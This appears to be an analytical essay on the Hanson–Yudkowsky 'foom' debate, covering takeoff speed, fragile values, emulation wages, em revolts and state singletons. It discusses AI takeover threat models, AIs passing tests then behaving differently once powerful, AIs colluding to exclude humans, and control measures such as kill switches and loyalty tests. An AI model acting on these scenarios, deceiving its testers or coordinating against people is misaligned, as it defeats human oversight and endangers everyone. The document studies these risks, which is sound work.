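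However, he did not consider a week surprisingly short. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. The age of the universe is about sixty powers of ten longer than the shortest physically meaningful time, and the range from a week to a century covers only four of those powers. Yudkowsky concluded that a foom would probably take less than a week or more than a century, and that in the second case a faster AI would overtake the slow one. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it is naive because it treats every power of ten as about equally likely, which nothing known about AI research supports. It also counts only computation, although an AI may have to wait for experiments and factories too.

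The weakness matters less than it seems, because Yudkowsky said his core argument would hold even if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

How fast the AI must grow therefore depends on how long the project can stay secret. A two-year foom is fast enough if the project can hide for two years, but if the news gets out after a month, the AI has little more than a month. Hanson said the scenario would be less of a concern with better surveillance of technology, for example, or if manufacturing depended on many distant suppliers that a single project would find hard to replace.

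### Why most goals would be bad

*Value is Fragile* argues for the last step. Yudkowsky claimed that unless the future reliably inherits human morals in detail, it will contain "almost nothing of worth". He thought that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the whole.

Yudkowsky's main example of a missing value is boredom. An AI with nearly every human value but no objection to repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another AI might keep the feelings that people enjoy but not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky was not certain that such a mind could exist. He claimed that more than one such omission could be fatal, not that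 every omission would be.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could be intelligent without getting bored. Boredom is useful because it leads people to explore, but he said an AI that wants as much as possible of something would explore for as long as that helps and then repeat the best option it has found. He thought wanting novelty for its own sake was a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans.

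An AI also would not notice that its goal was worthless and replace it. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, and changing its goal would lead to fewer. Yudkowsky said he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he expected a careless choice of goals to produce a universe "tiled with paperclips", which he considered dull as well as deadly.

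Yudkowsky expected a careless choice to turn out so badly because human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so it takes no special knowledge to predict that an arbitrary mind will fall outside that part. He thought that people make the same mistake about minds as a man in a story he had told in December. When a reporter asked about a new Australian lottery, the man put his chances at fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. He was treating a win as one of two possibilities, when it was one of millions of combinations.

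Engineers choose and test an AI's goals rather than drawing them at random, so the share of bad goals among all possible goals is a poor guide to the odds that a particular project will end up with one. Yudkowsky also needed to show that capable, well-meaning engineers would probably fail to give an AI good goals.

He gave reasons in "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions that he posted on 11 December. In what he called the default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that can improve itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable on the whole, but some also shift its goals by accident. Eventually the AI becomes smart enough to change itself without disturbing its goals, and from then on it keeps whatever goals it has at that point.

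A Friendly AI would have to keep the same goals through a billion modifications, and those goals would have to be the right ones. Yudkowsky did not think that an English instruction such as "make people happy" could specify them, and he opposed having programmers install their own moral opinions. He proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity would want after full reflection, then overwrite itself with the code that had the most coherent support. He admitted that he did not know how to build such an AI.

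### Could the builders test for it?

At first, Hanson was not sure which failure Yudkowsky had in mind. In "Friendly Projects vs. Products" he distinguished the risk that the winners of a race treat the losers badly from the risk that the new creatures turn on their makers. Yudkowsky immediately said he meant the second. Hanson thought developers had fairly strong reasons of their own to avoid that, and he expected trouble mainly from the few most overconfident project leaders. If all projects took the problem seriously, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow the work enough to follow what was happening.

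Hanson later added insurance to the list. He argued that an AI's developer, like the owner of a pit bull, should have to show an ability to pay for any harm it did, and that insurers who feared large claims would want tests. This works for ordinary accidents, but if an AI destroyed everything, no insurer could pay and nobody would be left to make a claim. Hanson had already noted a similar gap. A project might gain more from a cooperative creature than it would lose from an extremely destructive one, and he allowed that this could justify wider regulation.

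Yudkowsky rejected testing as a solution because an AI is in a different situation once it has become powerful, so good behaviour under test is not a fair sample of its later behaviour. Hanson was right to ask why watching AIs develop through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about their later values. Yudkowsky's objection shows that tests cannot give a guarantee, but they could still provide evidence and catch some failures early. However, the builders can test a near-human AI only if it stays near the human level long enough, and a foom that lasted a few days would hardly give them time.

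### Trade among agents with different goals

Hanson's other replies concern a world with many AIs, where he thought differences in values would matter much less. People cooperate on a huge scale with strangers whose values they do not share, because property rights and similar institutions let both sides gain. He expected emulations to do the same, and to refrain from exterminating humans mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among emulations.

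Yudkowsky thought this left out the weakest point. In his view, it was easier to argue that no AI would leave the other AIs behind than that the AIs together would not leave humans behind. He thought AIs with no built-in concern for people would all gain by excluding the "statue-slow, defenseless" humans from the system, and would easily agree to do so. Hanson answered that it would be hard to remove one group of owners while preserving the institutions that protected the others. He also asked why an AI would be completely selfish just because nobody had designed it to be friendly.

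This stemmed from a disagreement about why people cooperate. Yudkowsky attributed much cooperation to an evolved sense of honour and loyalty. In some failed states the police stop buses to collect bribes, and he thought that police without this sense would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies, unless they expected more bribes later. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish agents cooperate, and that such agents would need somewhat more policing, but not vastly more.

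Yudkowsky then explained that he had been talking about selfish humans, who cannot keep watch on everyone who might betray them. AIs, he said, could monitor all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code. He expected them to coordinate very well, which was why he feared them even without a local explosion. His argument therefore does not require a single dominant AI, provided that many AIs are indifferent to people and can act together against them.

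AIs that could not act together might fight instead. Shulman had argued that a lineage that cared about its final share of resources would value a 1% chance of winning the whole solar system as highly as a peaceful split among a hundred lineages. Hanson disagreed in "Evolved Desires", using a result from the mathematics of evolution. If a lineage multiplies its resources by a factor *r* in each period, its final total is the product of all the *r*s, so a single zero makes the total zero. Over many independent periods, creatures with a wide range of attitudes to the final total do best by maximising the average of log *r*. Shulman's gamble gives a 1% chance of *r* = 100 and a 99% chance of *r* = 0. The average of *r* is 1, the same as not gambling, but the average of log *r* is minus infinity, so these creatures would refuse the gamble.

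Shulman objected that the result assumes an endless series of gambles, whereas the resources within reach are finite. Creatures with foresight could be cautious while caution helped them and gamble when it no longer did. Hanson replied that they would have to be very confident that a conflict was the last one. Neither persuaded the other. Even if Hanson was right, caution restrains only an agent that might lose. Yudkowsky observed that an AI content with merely enough would be less of a threat in a competition, because it would generally try to take over only if it knew it could win. In a local explosion, such an AI might well know that it could win.

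### What people hand on to their descendants

By 9 December Hanson had come to think that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about humanity's heritage. In "Two Visions of Heritage" he described it as a vast stock of innovations that competition had built up in cells, minds and the habits of hunting, farming and industry, along with the beliefs and values that came with them. In his vision, people's descendants would keep adding to this stock and their values would keep changing. In Yudkowsky's vision, as Hanson saw it, a small team of geniuses would build an AI that reinvented everything from scratch and remade the universe according to what the team had told it to love. Yudkowsky said this was not even a poor representation of his views.

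He asked what would be good about Hanson's future if almost nobody in it shared Hanson's values. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it. He suggested emulations that were only mildly upset by death, because other recent copies of them would live on, as an example of a change he could accept. This does not quite meet the objection, because emulations would begin as copies of human minds and inherit most human values, including any taste for novelty, while an AI written from scratch might inherit none.

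### Law instead of values

Hanson gave his fullest alternative in October 2009, after a workshop at which most of about two dozen experts had agreed that future robots must have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and not fear for their lives or property, and few would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. While robots have roughly human abilities, Hanson argued, people should likewise want them to be capable, peaceful and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like retirees with few skills to sell. They will need the robots to respect their property, and in such a rich world even a small income should buy a comfortable life. He thought this would work best if robots used the same law with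 humans as they used among themselves.

A reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and warned that fair markets would not survive under a singleton. Another asked why engineers, if they could make robots value obeying the law, should not also give them other good values.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, examines the idea more closely. Its author had doubted Hanson's claim but came to accept part of it. Law works because a large majority will side with the victim whenever the strong attack the weak. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must win over most of the enforcers without being reported, and those who join have to worry that they will be the next victims. Neither obstacle depends on human kindness, so both might hold among AIs. They weaken if a few agents hold most of the power, since three conspirators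 can agree more easily than millions. They also weaken if an obvious line separates humans from robots, because the robots could then rob humans without expecting to turn on one another next. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws.

None of this restrains an agent that is stronger than all its enforcers together. If one AI holds 60% of the world's power, a united coalition of everyone else has only 40%. The post concedes that such an agent already has its majority. The AI might still obey the law if obedience were one of its final goals, but then its values would be restraining it, rather than enforcement. Hanson's preference for law is thus a reply to fears about many AIs, and it depends on his belief that no single AI will become much more powerful than the others.

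In a later comment on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, summarised in *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed that courts start early in consistently enforcing retirement and bequest contracts. The practice might then become so entrenched that humanity's descendants would be afraid to break it, in case other contracts failed too. He had conceded in 2008 that they would refuse to enforce a system that gave most of the world's income to a few ancient owners, but thought they would respect more limited rights to things such as land and sunlight. Yudkowsky had asked how the AIs would replace the legal system if they refused to enforce the larger claims. The question is awkward for Hanson, because AIs that could safely cancel the large claims might be able to cancel the small ones too.

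Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the Virginia Law Review, give trade a larger role. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that humans and AIs could make many small exchanges that benefit both. Either side would then lose future gains if it attacked the other. This is a stronger reason for peace than respect for law alone, but it lasts only while people have something worth buying. By the time people retire in Hanson's scenario, they would have little to sell, and their safety would depend mostly on the AIs' need to keep the peace with one another.

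## 2008: the emulation economy and its subsistence wages

In "Emulations Go Foom", posted on 22 November 2008, Hanson described the crowded world he expected. He chose emulations because they were the AI scenario he understood best, and for simplicity he assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence existed yet. He wanted to know whether such a world would depend on anyone getting a machine's goals right.

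### From the first em to an em economy

An em that costs more to run than a human worker earns has little direct commercial value. But Hanson thought the exclusive right to make ems that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success might be worthwhile for society. He doubted that anyone who controlled a trillion dollars would believe in such a project, because too many clever-looking people make crazy claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from them what to avoid.

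Eventually one project would make an em that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson could imagine few ways of emulating a brain, so he expected the other projects to use similar methods and doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would use its lead to make the em cheaper, trying shortcuts and checking that the em stayed sane after each one. Hanson expected costs to fall by several powers of ten before further savings became hard to find.

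Yudkowsky thought this conceded too much. He argued that if engineers could make an em a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane, they would understand it well enough to make it smarter too, and the scenario would no longer be about ordinary human minds in computers. Hanson replied that the first em would probably copy far more detail than it needed, so much of the saving would come from leaving out detail.

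A project would start selling ems once they cost much less than the wages of some profession whose members were willing to be scanned. Regulators and employers might then take months or years to adapt. The first project to make a working em might not be the first to sell one, and the first seller might not reach the lowest costs. The winners could become far richer than Bill Gates, and the leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But Hanson did not see how anyone could take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

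Ems would then work on improving ems and computer chips. Since factories could produce new workers as fast as they could build hardware, the whole economy would settle into a faster rate of growth. Ems and their owners would dominate this economy.

The word "owners" alarmed readers, and much of the early discussion was about slavery. Hanson answered with a passage from his IEEE Spectrum article, which said that cheap ems might be illegal, or slaves, or free minds who either rented their bodies and faced "eviction" if they did not pay, or were in debt and faced "repossession". An em's body here is whatever hardware runs it, with or without a robot attached. Hanson preferred free ems, but said that his conclusions mostly did not depend on their legal status. Hanson (1998) had made the same point on a mailing list, when a reader accused his growth model of assuming slavery.

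### Why wages fall to the cost of a copy

The wage argument comes from *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). Hanson imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an em who works as a contract lawyer. The original would keep her possessions, spouse and job, while the copy would start with only her training. The original might agree if she thought the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages were well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of her own hardware and still be glad to exist while paying off the loan. An em who reasons this way will keep making copies until wages fall to her minimum.

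Even if most ems refused, copies of one willing lawyer could fill the whole profession, because they would need neither a childhood nor law school. Wages for contract lawyers would fall to roughly the lowest that any willing em lawyer would accept, and many existing lawyers would lose their work even as the number of lawyers grew. Hanson's one condition was that there be too many willing ems for them to conspire to keep wages up.

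Hanson argued that human incomes have risen for several centuries because people reproduce slowly. He expected evolution to eventually favour people who want large families, but he thought the economy would soon grow faster than people can have babies. Ems would not have this limit, so *Malthusian dynamics*, in which a population grows until its typical member earns only enough to exist, could return even while total wealth grew faster than ever.

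Few people today would choose to work for bare subsistence, so values would at first stop wages from falling that low. Hanson did not expect this to last, because a copy inherits the original's values much more reliably than a child inherits a parent's, and lenders would look for capable people who accept a hard life, as they are the most likely to repay. He did not expect ems to become as poor as possible, because lineages that copied themselves recklessly would lose out to those that earned the best long-term return. Leisure that made an em more productive would therefore survive, and other "frills" would go. Selection would also favour ems who, like those Hanson later described to Yudkowsky, were only mildly upset by death and thought it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

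Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), put the argument into a standard model of economic growth:

*Y* = *A* · *L*^α · *K*^β · *M*^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is every other kind of capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson changed the model by splitting labour into two interchangeable parts, *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it.

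While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines, so *U* is zero. The wage is then α*Y*/*H*, which rises with output per person. Better computers raise human wages in this phase, because they make a worker's time more valuable. Once hardware is cheap enough, investors start buying machine workers, and keep buying until a unit of machine labour earns no more than the hardware costs to use. From then on the wage is

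wage = (*I* + *d*) · *P*

where *P* is the price of the hardware, *I* is the interest rate and *d* is the rate at which the price is falling. The wage has to cover the interest on the money tied up in the hardware and the hardware's loss of value. If both rates are steady, the wage falls exactly as fast as the price of computers. Human workers get the same wage for the same work, because an employer can always run another machine instead.

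The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the hardware to run one em halves in price every two years, and a year's use of it costs 80% of its price. Suppose also that an em and a human do the same job equally well, but the human needs $15,000 a year to live and the em needs only its hardware.

| Year | Price of hardware for one em | Yearly cost of running it | Em's wage | Human's wage |
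|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $160,000 | no ems hired | $80,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 | $12,500 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If an employer offered $60,000 in year 4, someone with $50,000 of spare hardware would run an em on it to take the job, and others would do the same until the wage fell back to $40,000. The em can live on its wage in every year it works, but by year 8 the human can't. Hanson writes in his paper that wages might fall below human subsistence if machines could subsist on less.

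Hanson illustrated the model with values he considered conservative. With computer prices halving every two years, world output grew 4.3% a year before machine workers and 45% a year after them, doubling about every 18 months. The change could also come with little warning, and wages would have been rising for a long time before they fell. In a version of the model where computers take over one type of job after another, they could go from a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in four years, if output per person grew 22% a year in that time and the human advantage was three times as large in the harder jobs.

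In the model, human wages can also keep rising with the economy if people will pay for service by a real human, perhaps for the status it brings, or if there is no limit to the human advantage in the hardest jobs. Hanson's prediction of falling wages therefore depends on machines becoming good enough at nearly everything and on buyers not caring who did the work.

### Living on capital

In the model, a human's income need not fall with the wage. If humans keep a constant share of the world's capital, their income from it grows as fast as the economy. Suppose the worker in the table owned shares worth $50,000 in year 2, and their value doubled every 18 months along with the economy. If the worker spent none of the gains, the shares would be worth $800,000 by year 8, after four doublings. A worker with no savings would have only $10,000 to live on.

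In 1994 Hanson advised readers to hold mutual funds and real estate, look for ways to sell shares in their future wages, and save more. He claimed that an em transition could make almost everyone better off, since total wealth would rise, and that people could stop working and still get richer. For this to happen, ordinary people would have to own a reasonable spread of assets, and the law would have to let lenders collect from ems, since human owners would get much of their income from loans to ems. Hanson worried that people who had not diversified would later demand that politicians fix their mistake. In that case he recommended taxing ems and compensating the losers rather than banning copies, though he noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

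The ems would also have to keep respecting human property. Hanson relied on their fear of being the next victims, which also supports law among AIs, and compared an em revolt to short people killing all the tall people overnight. He admitted that violence is more common between groups that live apart or belong to sharply separated classes, so he wanted ems to live and work among humans and warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

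That advice is hard to reconcile with the economy he predicted. Ems could run many times faster than humans and spend most of their time with other ems. They would earn just enough to exist, while humans lived on the proceeds. A tax large enough to support humans without capital might also be heavy enough that he would expect it to provoke a revolt.

### The Alices and the Bobs

Yudkowsky objected to "Emulations Go Foom" because he did not find it "historically realistic" that a huge population of smarter and faster minds with ordinary human drives would let humans trade them like assets for more than a week. Shulman developed the objection the next day in his post "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". He accepted Hanson's economics and asked what life would be like for the ems.

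A kind of em that did a job slightly better than others could outbid them for hardware until it had taken over the whole trade. Training would keep producing such advantages. An em living at subsistence could not spare thousands of hours to study, so an investor would pay for one em to learn a new skill, then copy it and collect the profit. The copies would replace the ems who had not been trained. Without wages, the displaced ems could not pay for the hardware they ran on, so they would stop existing. Most of the population would be poor and would have good reason to expect the same end soon.

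In Shulman's example, one of Google's server farms holds millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all specialised in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob, an em who knows the new language, offer to do the work more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them. Shulman asked whether millions of closely related minds would accept this quietly, or would use politics and violence to take what they needed from the owners of capital. They would have many allies, because most other ems would expect to be evicted next.

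This reverses Hanson's argument about tall people. Ems in the em economy already normally expect to be the next victims, which gives them a reason to unite against the owners.

Hanson had predicted a world in which humans stayed rich and nobody took over. Shulman concluded that Hanson could not be confident of both. If nobody can control the ems, they will probably take capital from its owners, including the capital that humans live on. If someone can control them well enough that whole lineages go to their deaths when the rent is due, the same methods could produce an obedient em population that a single group could use to build a singleton.

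Shulman added, in the comments on Hanson's post, that humans could lose out even without violence. Modern societies often redistribute income, and an equal division between humans and ems would leave humans below subsistence because they cost more to keep alive. In the table's final year, an equal income of $10,000 would support an em but not a human. He also thought history gave rich minorities little reason to feel safe, since most genocides of the past century had involved robbing and murdering a group more prosperous than its neighbours.

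### Hanson's reply, and whether it works

Hanson replied on 24 November in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He argued that hunters could not have imagined how farming life would work, that farmers could not have imagined industrial life, and that both would have found the new ways repugnant. Throughout history, he said, people with ordinary personalities had lived with slavery, starvation, the killing of the unproductive old, and even genocide, and the great majority of their societies were not totalitarian. People in rich societies can treat each death as a calamity, but poor cultures have found many ways to accept death. He therefore denied that his scenario needed abnormally obedient ems.

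He also expected lenders to see the problem coming. They might have to promise an em an acceptable retirement before it would agree to a loan, perhaps unending life in a cheap, slow simulation. An em that ran at a thousandth of normal speed would need only about a thousandth of the computing power. But Hanson thought that cultures able to do without such guarantees, and still suffer few revolts, would have a substantial competitive advantage. On his own account, then, competition would tend to remove the kindest solution. He listed six other ways to avoid revolts without slavery:

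1. Build a device into each em's hardware that can find it and switch it off when repossession is due.
2. Introduce better versions gradually, so that rebels find it hard to choose a moment to act together.
3. Avoid housing large numbers of ems close together if they will become obsolete at about the same time.
4. Train the copies of one mind in several different ways, so that the whole clan does not end when one skill loses its value.
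5. Choose ems with no history of revolt, including in simulated tests of whether they would rebel.
6. Let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and carry out the eviction.

Hanson did not know which would work best, but he was willing to bet that something would. He did not think any of them obviously led to a world government.

Shulman agreed that such methods might work and said he had already considered the devices and the tests. He thought this confirmed the dilemma, because the scenario required powerful methods of control. Hanson answered that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether applicants have a peaceful work history, and that neither practice comes close to producing a totalitarian world. He asked Shulman for his model of how one would arise. Shulman said he had a detailed model, but that explaining it would take several posts.

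Hanson's reply partly answers Shulman's argument. Preventing a revolt is easier than building a singleton. Staggered replacement, scattered housing and varied training only stop large numbers of ems from acting together, which is enough to prevent a revolt. A singleton needs large numbers of ems who will reliably act together for one purpose, possibly for a very long time. Shulman moves too quickly from the ability to prevent a revolt to the ability to build a singleton.

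The other three methods do carry over. A switch in every body gives great power to anyone who controls all the switches, and a government might well be able to control them. Tests that identify ems who never rebel would also identify suitable soldiers and police. Eviction by other copies works only if copies trust one another even when one is ending another's life. That much trust is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim two days earlier that copies would be too quarrelsome to hold a strong cartel together.

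Hanson could still say that many rival owners would hold these tools, so no single group could use them on everyone. That may be true, but the em economy does not guarantee that power would be distributed this way. Shulman suspected that a government with an early lead would be tempted to use the tools before the rivals existed. He asked Hanson for the probability that a secret state project with a six-month lead could do this, but Hanson did not give one.

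The reply also gives little reason to think humans would be safe. Even if poor people have often put up with poverty and early death, they may not have left a small, rich and economically useless minority alone. All six methods are ways to stop ems from rebelling, and they would have to keep working for many generations of em life, which at high speeds might fit into a few human years.

### Who called this world a danger?

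When commenters attacked the ethics of his scenario, Hanson said he had made no ethical claims. In 1994 he had written that a fall in emulations' wealth per copy "would not be a bad thing from their point of view", because they had chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents choose children over a life of leisure. His main worry then was that delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal, and he encouraged researchers to speed it up.

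In the debate he put this in economic terms. If possible people could take part in the bargaining, they would prefer the chance of a short life to no life. And if the market had no side effects on third parties, its outcome would be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other arrangement could make everyone better off. Shulman replied that people who do not exist cannot take part in present bargains. The ems who did exist would probably say that their lives were worth living, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since lenders would have selected them for saying so. The condition about side effects is also demanding. A fall in other workers' wages does not violate it, because their customers gain what the workers lose. But violent expropriation or a wasteful race for resources, both of which Shulman feared, would violate it.

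Shulman did use the language of danger. He wrote of "the apocalyptic competitive scenario" and thought that the ems in a well-run project would stay united to prevent it. He listed humans being permanently unable to find work that paid more than a subsistence wage, the possible extinction of biological humans, unequal access to the future, and "burning the cosmic commons". Yudkowsky objected too, mainly to what firms would do to the ems, and he asked in disbelief whether Hanson was really dismissing the possibility of conflict between ems and humans. Yudkowsky (1998) had raised a related worry ten years earlier, when Hanson announced his growth paper, by referring him to Gubrud's work on nanotechnology and international security. In a passage that Hanson (1998) quoted in his answer, Gubrud argues that fully automated military production would be unstable between rough equals because each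 would feel pressure to strike first.

Shulman took the phrase about the commons from Hanson himself. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) modelled a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star system, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Colonists may have many different aims, but those at the front of the wave will eventually be the ones who devote everything to sustaining the highest average speed, because anyone who stops to build something lasting falls behind. Losses would be enormous, and at the leading edge an average of only one of the "seeds" that a settlement launches would survive to found another. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling, leaves the slow-burning trunks, and occasionally misses a sapling.

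He wrote the paper to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, not as a warning. The missed sapling stands for Earth's solar system, which such a wave might have passed long ago. But the mechanism is the same as in the em economy. Where nobody limits competition, those who spend on anything except growth lose ground to those who do not, and over time the survivors' values come to favour growth. In a book chapter on the colonisation frontier, Hanson (2008) said that the outcome would depend on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

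The mechanism may also be weaker in space than the 1998 model implies. Hanson assumed colonists would make short hops between stars, giving selection many generations to act. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that colonists who travel very long distances in one step would go through few generations, so internal competition might lead them to different strategies. This limit would not apply to ems on Earth, which Hanson expected to go through many generations quickly.

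In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom had already judged this kind of future to be a catastrophe. He argued against the comfortable belief that evolution tends to produce more worthwhile forms of life, and described two ways it might do the opposite among uploads. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules for efficiency, until the economy is full of complex activity but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but give up humour, art, play, love and everything else people enjoy for its own sake, because non-stop work is more profitable. In both, uploads lose their "frills", as Hanson's ems do, and Bostrom thought either could eliminate everything of value without a war or a malicious machine. No person or state could prevent this alone, because anyone who kept the frills would be at a disadvantage against those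 who did not. He concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution, which would take a singleton to carry out.

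## 2008: races, total war and the case for a singleton

Bostrom proposed a singleton as the remedy for runaway competition. Shulman thought the race to build ems might produce one anyway. His guest post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" appeared on 22 November 2008, the same day as Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom". It starts at the point in Hanson's scenario when a project can first run an em for less than the em's labour would earn. Hanson expected the project to begin selling ems at about that point. Shulman considered what would happen if the project instead kept its ems and had them work on making better ones.

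### Researchers who can be copied

Before that moment, a large project might employ thousands of engineers of very mixed ability, and each newcomer has to learn how the project's design works. Afterwards, the project can run a copy of one of its best engineers at high speed until the em has mastered a new field, then make as many copies of the trained em as its computers can hold. The number of computers then limits the work, rather than the number of human experts.

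Shulman's post in Hanson and Yudkowsky describes this with three quantities. Knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into em design so far. Hardware, *h*, is the computing equipment the project has. Efficiency, *e*, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. A better design needs less hardware for each em, so *e* depends on *s*. The project has *h* · *e* researchers at work, and its knowledge therefore grows at the rate

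d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

Shulman left the equation unsolved, but it is easy to solve if *e* = *c* · *s*^*p*, where *c* and *p* are constants. Let *s*₀ be the knowledge at the start. When *p* is 1, *s* = *s*₀ · exp(*hct*), which is steady exponential growth. For any other *p*,

*s*^(1−*p*) = *s*₀^(1−*p*) + (1 − *p*) · *hct*

If *p* is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and *s* becomes infinite at a definite date, though physical limits would stop this first. The table uses invented figures for a project that has already done 10,000 researcher-years of work and has enough hardware to run 10,000 ems at human speed.

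| Efficiency grows in proportion to | First doubling of knowledge | Second | Third | Long-run course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*s* | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | slows down |
| *s* | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | steady |
| *s*² | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | infinite after 12 months |

Shulman wrote that steady doubling would need a different function *e*(*s*) for each value of *h*, and that ten times as much hardware would turn it into an immediate explosion. This is true only of doubling at one particular speed. As long as *h* is fixed, it multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, so ten times the hardware makes the same history happen ten times faster. Each time listed in the table falls to a tenth, but growth still slows in the first row and stays steady in the second. Whether there is an explosion depends on the shape of *e*(*s*), and Shulman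 gave no evidence about that shape.

A faster clock could still decide a race. Suppose the project in the first row gets a thousand times as much hardware. After a year, its knowledge has grown about 250,000-fold and its efficiency about 500-fold, if the square-root relation holds that far. Its growth slows throughout the year, but a rival with ordinary hardware is still not much past its first doubling. The equation exaggerates what a large team can do, because it treats a million ems working for one year as equal to one em working for a million years.

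Shulman saw two ways to get the hardware. A government could hand over a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of ems. A private firm would have to stay hidden, because he expected any government that found out to seize the technology under national security law. The firm could sell music, books and computer games through a website without mentioning that ems had made them. It could also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for server time, using arguments, lavish promises or blackmail to get it.

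### What research costs the leader

Hanson thought the argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". A firm that sells ems for more than they cost becomes rich, but anyone rich can pay for research. Being good at making ems therefore does not by itself make a firm good at finding ways to make them cheaper. Yudkowsky answered that whoever has the cheapest ems gets the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is the value of what one gives up by using a thing one way rather than another.

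Suppose an em costs the project $20,000 a year to run, and a customer would pay $100,000 a year for its work. By Hanson's reasoning, keeping the em for research really costs the project the $100,000 it gives up, and a rival can hire an equally good researcher for the same amount. He added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves at cost, they would form large cooperatives, but that in practice conglomerates are usually more efficient once they break up into smaller firms.

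Shulman replied that the first project to make cheap ems would be the only one that knew how. It could turn money into research by renting computers, while everyone else still had to hire people. It would also have a commercial reason not to sell its ems, since a sale might reveal the design to competitors, who would then drive prices down. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman thought this assumed enforceable contracts, and that no court could make a borrower repay once it had gone through an intelligence explosion.

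Hanson's objection holds only if the leader has customers to give up. But he expected regulators and employers to take months or years to accept ems. If the leader can sell little of its ems' labour in that time, keeping an em for research costs little more than the $20,000. Once an open market exists, rivals can rent ems too, and the leader's advantage shrinks. How far ahead the leader gets therefore depends on how much it can improve before that market opens.

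### A state with loyal copies

Hanson had suggested that the leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. Shulman, commenting on "Emulations Go Foom", described a much more extreme outcome. In his scenario, a nation with a large share of the world's computers develops emulation in a programme like the Manhattan Project. It scans only people who are intelligent, expert and loyal. It can test their copies' loyalty more thoroughly than anyone could test a human's, even in ways that destroy the copy. It regularly replaces working ems with earlier saved versions to keep their values from drifting.

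Some of these ems control military robots and watch the human population, which makes rebellion hopeless. A foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it does today. Other ems do research at a thousand or a million times human speed. Within days they gain the ability to build infrastructure rapidly, and they then extend the state's control to the rest of the planet. The result is a singleton with whatever values the national project had.

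Hanson doubted that early ems would cooperate so well. He thought commercial projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and saw no reason to expect fanatical loyalty from them. He observed that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running such a project, and suggested that everyone agree to prevent that. Shulman did not believe that a president who understood the stakes would leave emulation to a private firm, and thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

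He also thought the people in charge need not be tyrants. Social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might do the same because they feared uncontrolled competition more. They could use their lead to disarm the world's dictatorships, whereas publishing the technology would give some other state or group the chance to dominate. This is the most troubling part of the scenario because it gives well-meaning people a reason to seize power first.

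Secrecy would be difficult but not impossible. Hanson said that human projects leak far more information than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. Shulman answered that people often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armies have kept many for long periods when the people involved supported their aims. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping its work secret from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but it had more success with the Nazis. Loyal copies would presumably leak less than the project did in either case.

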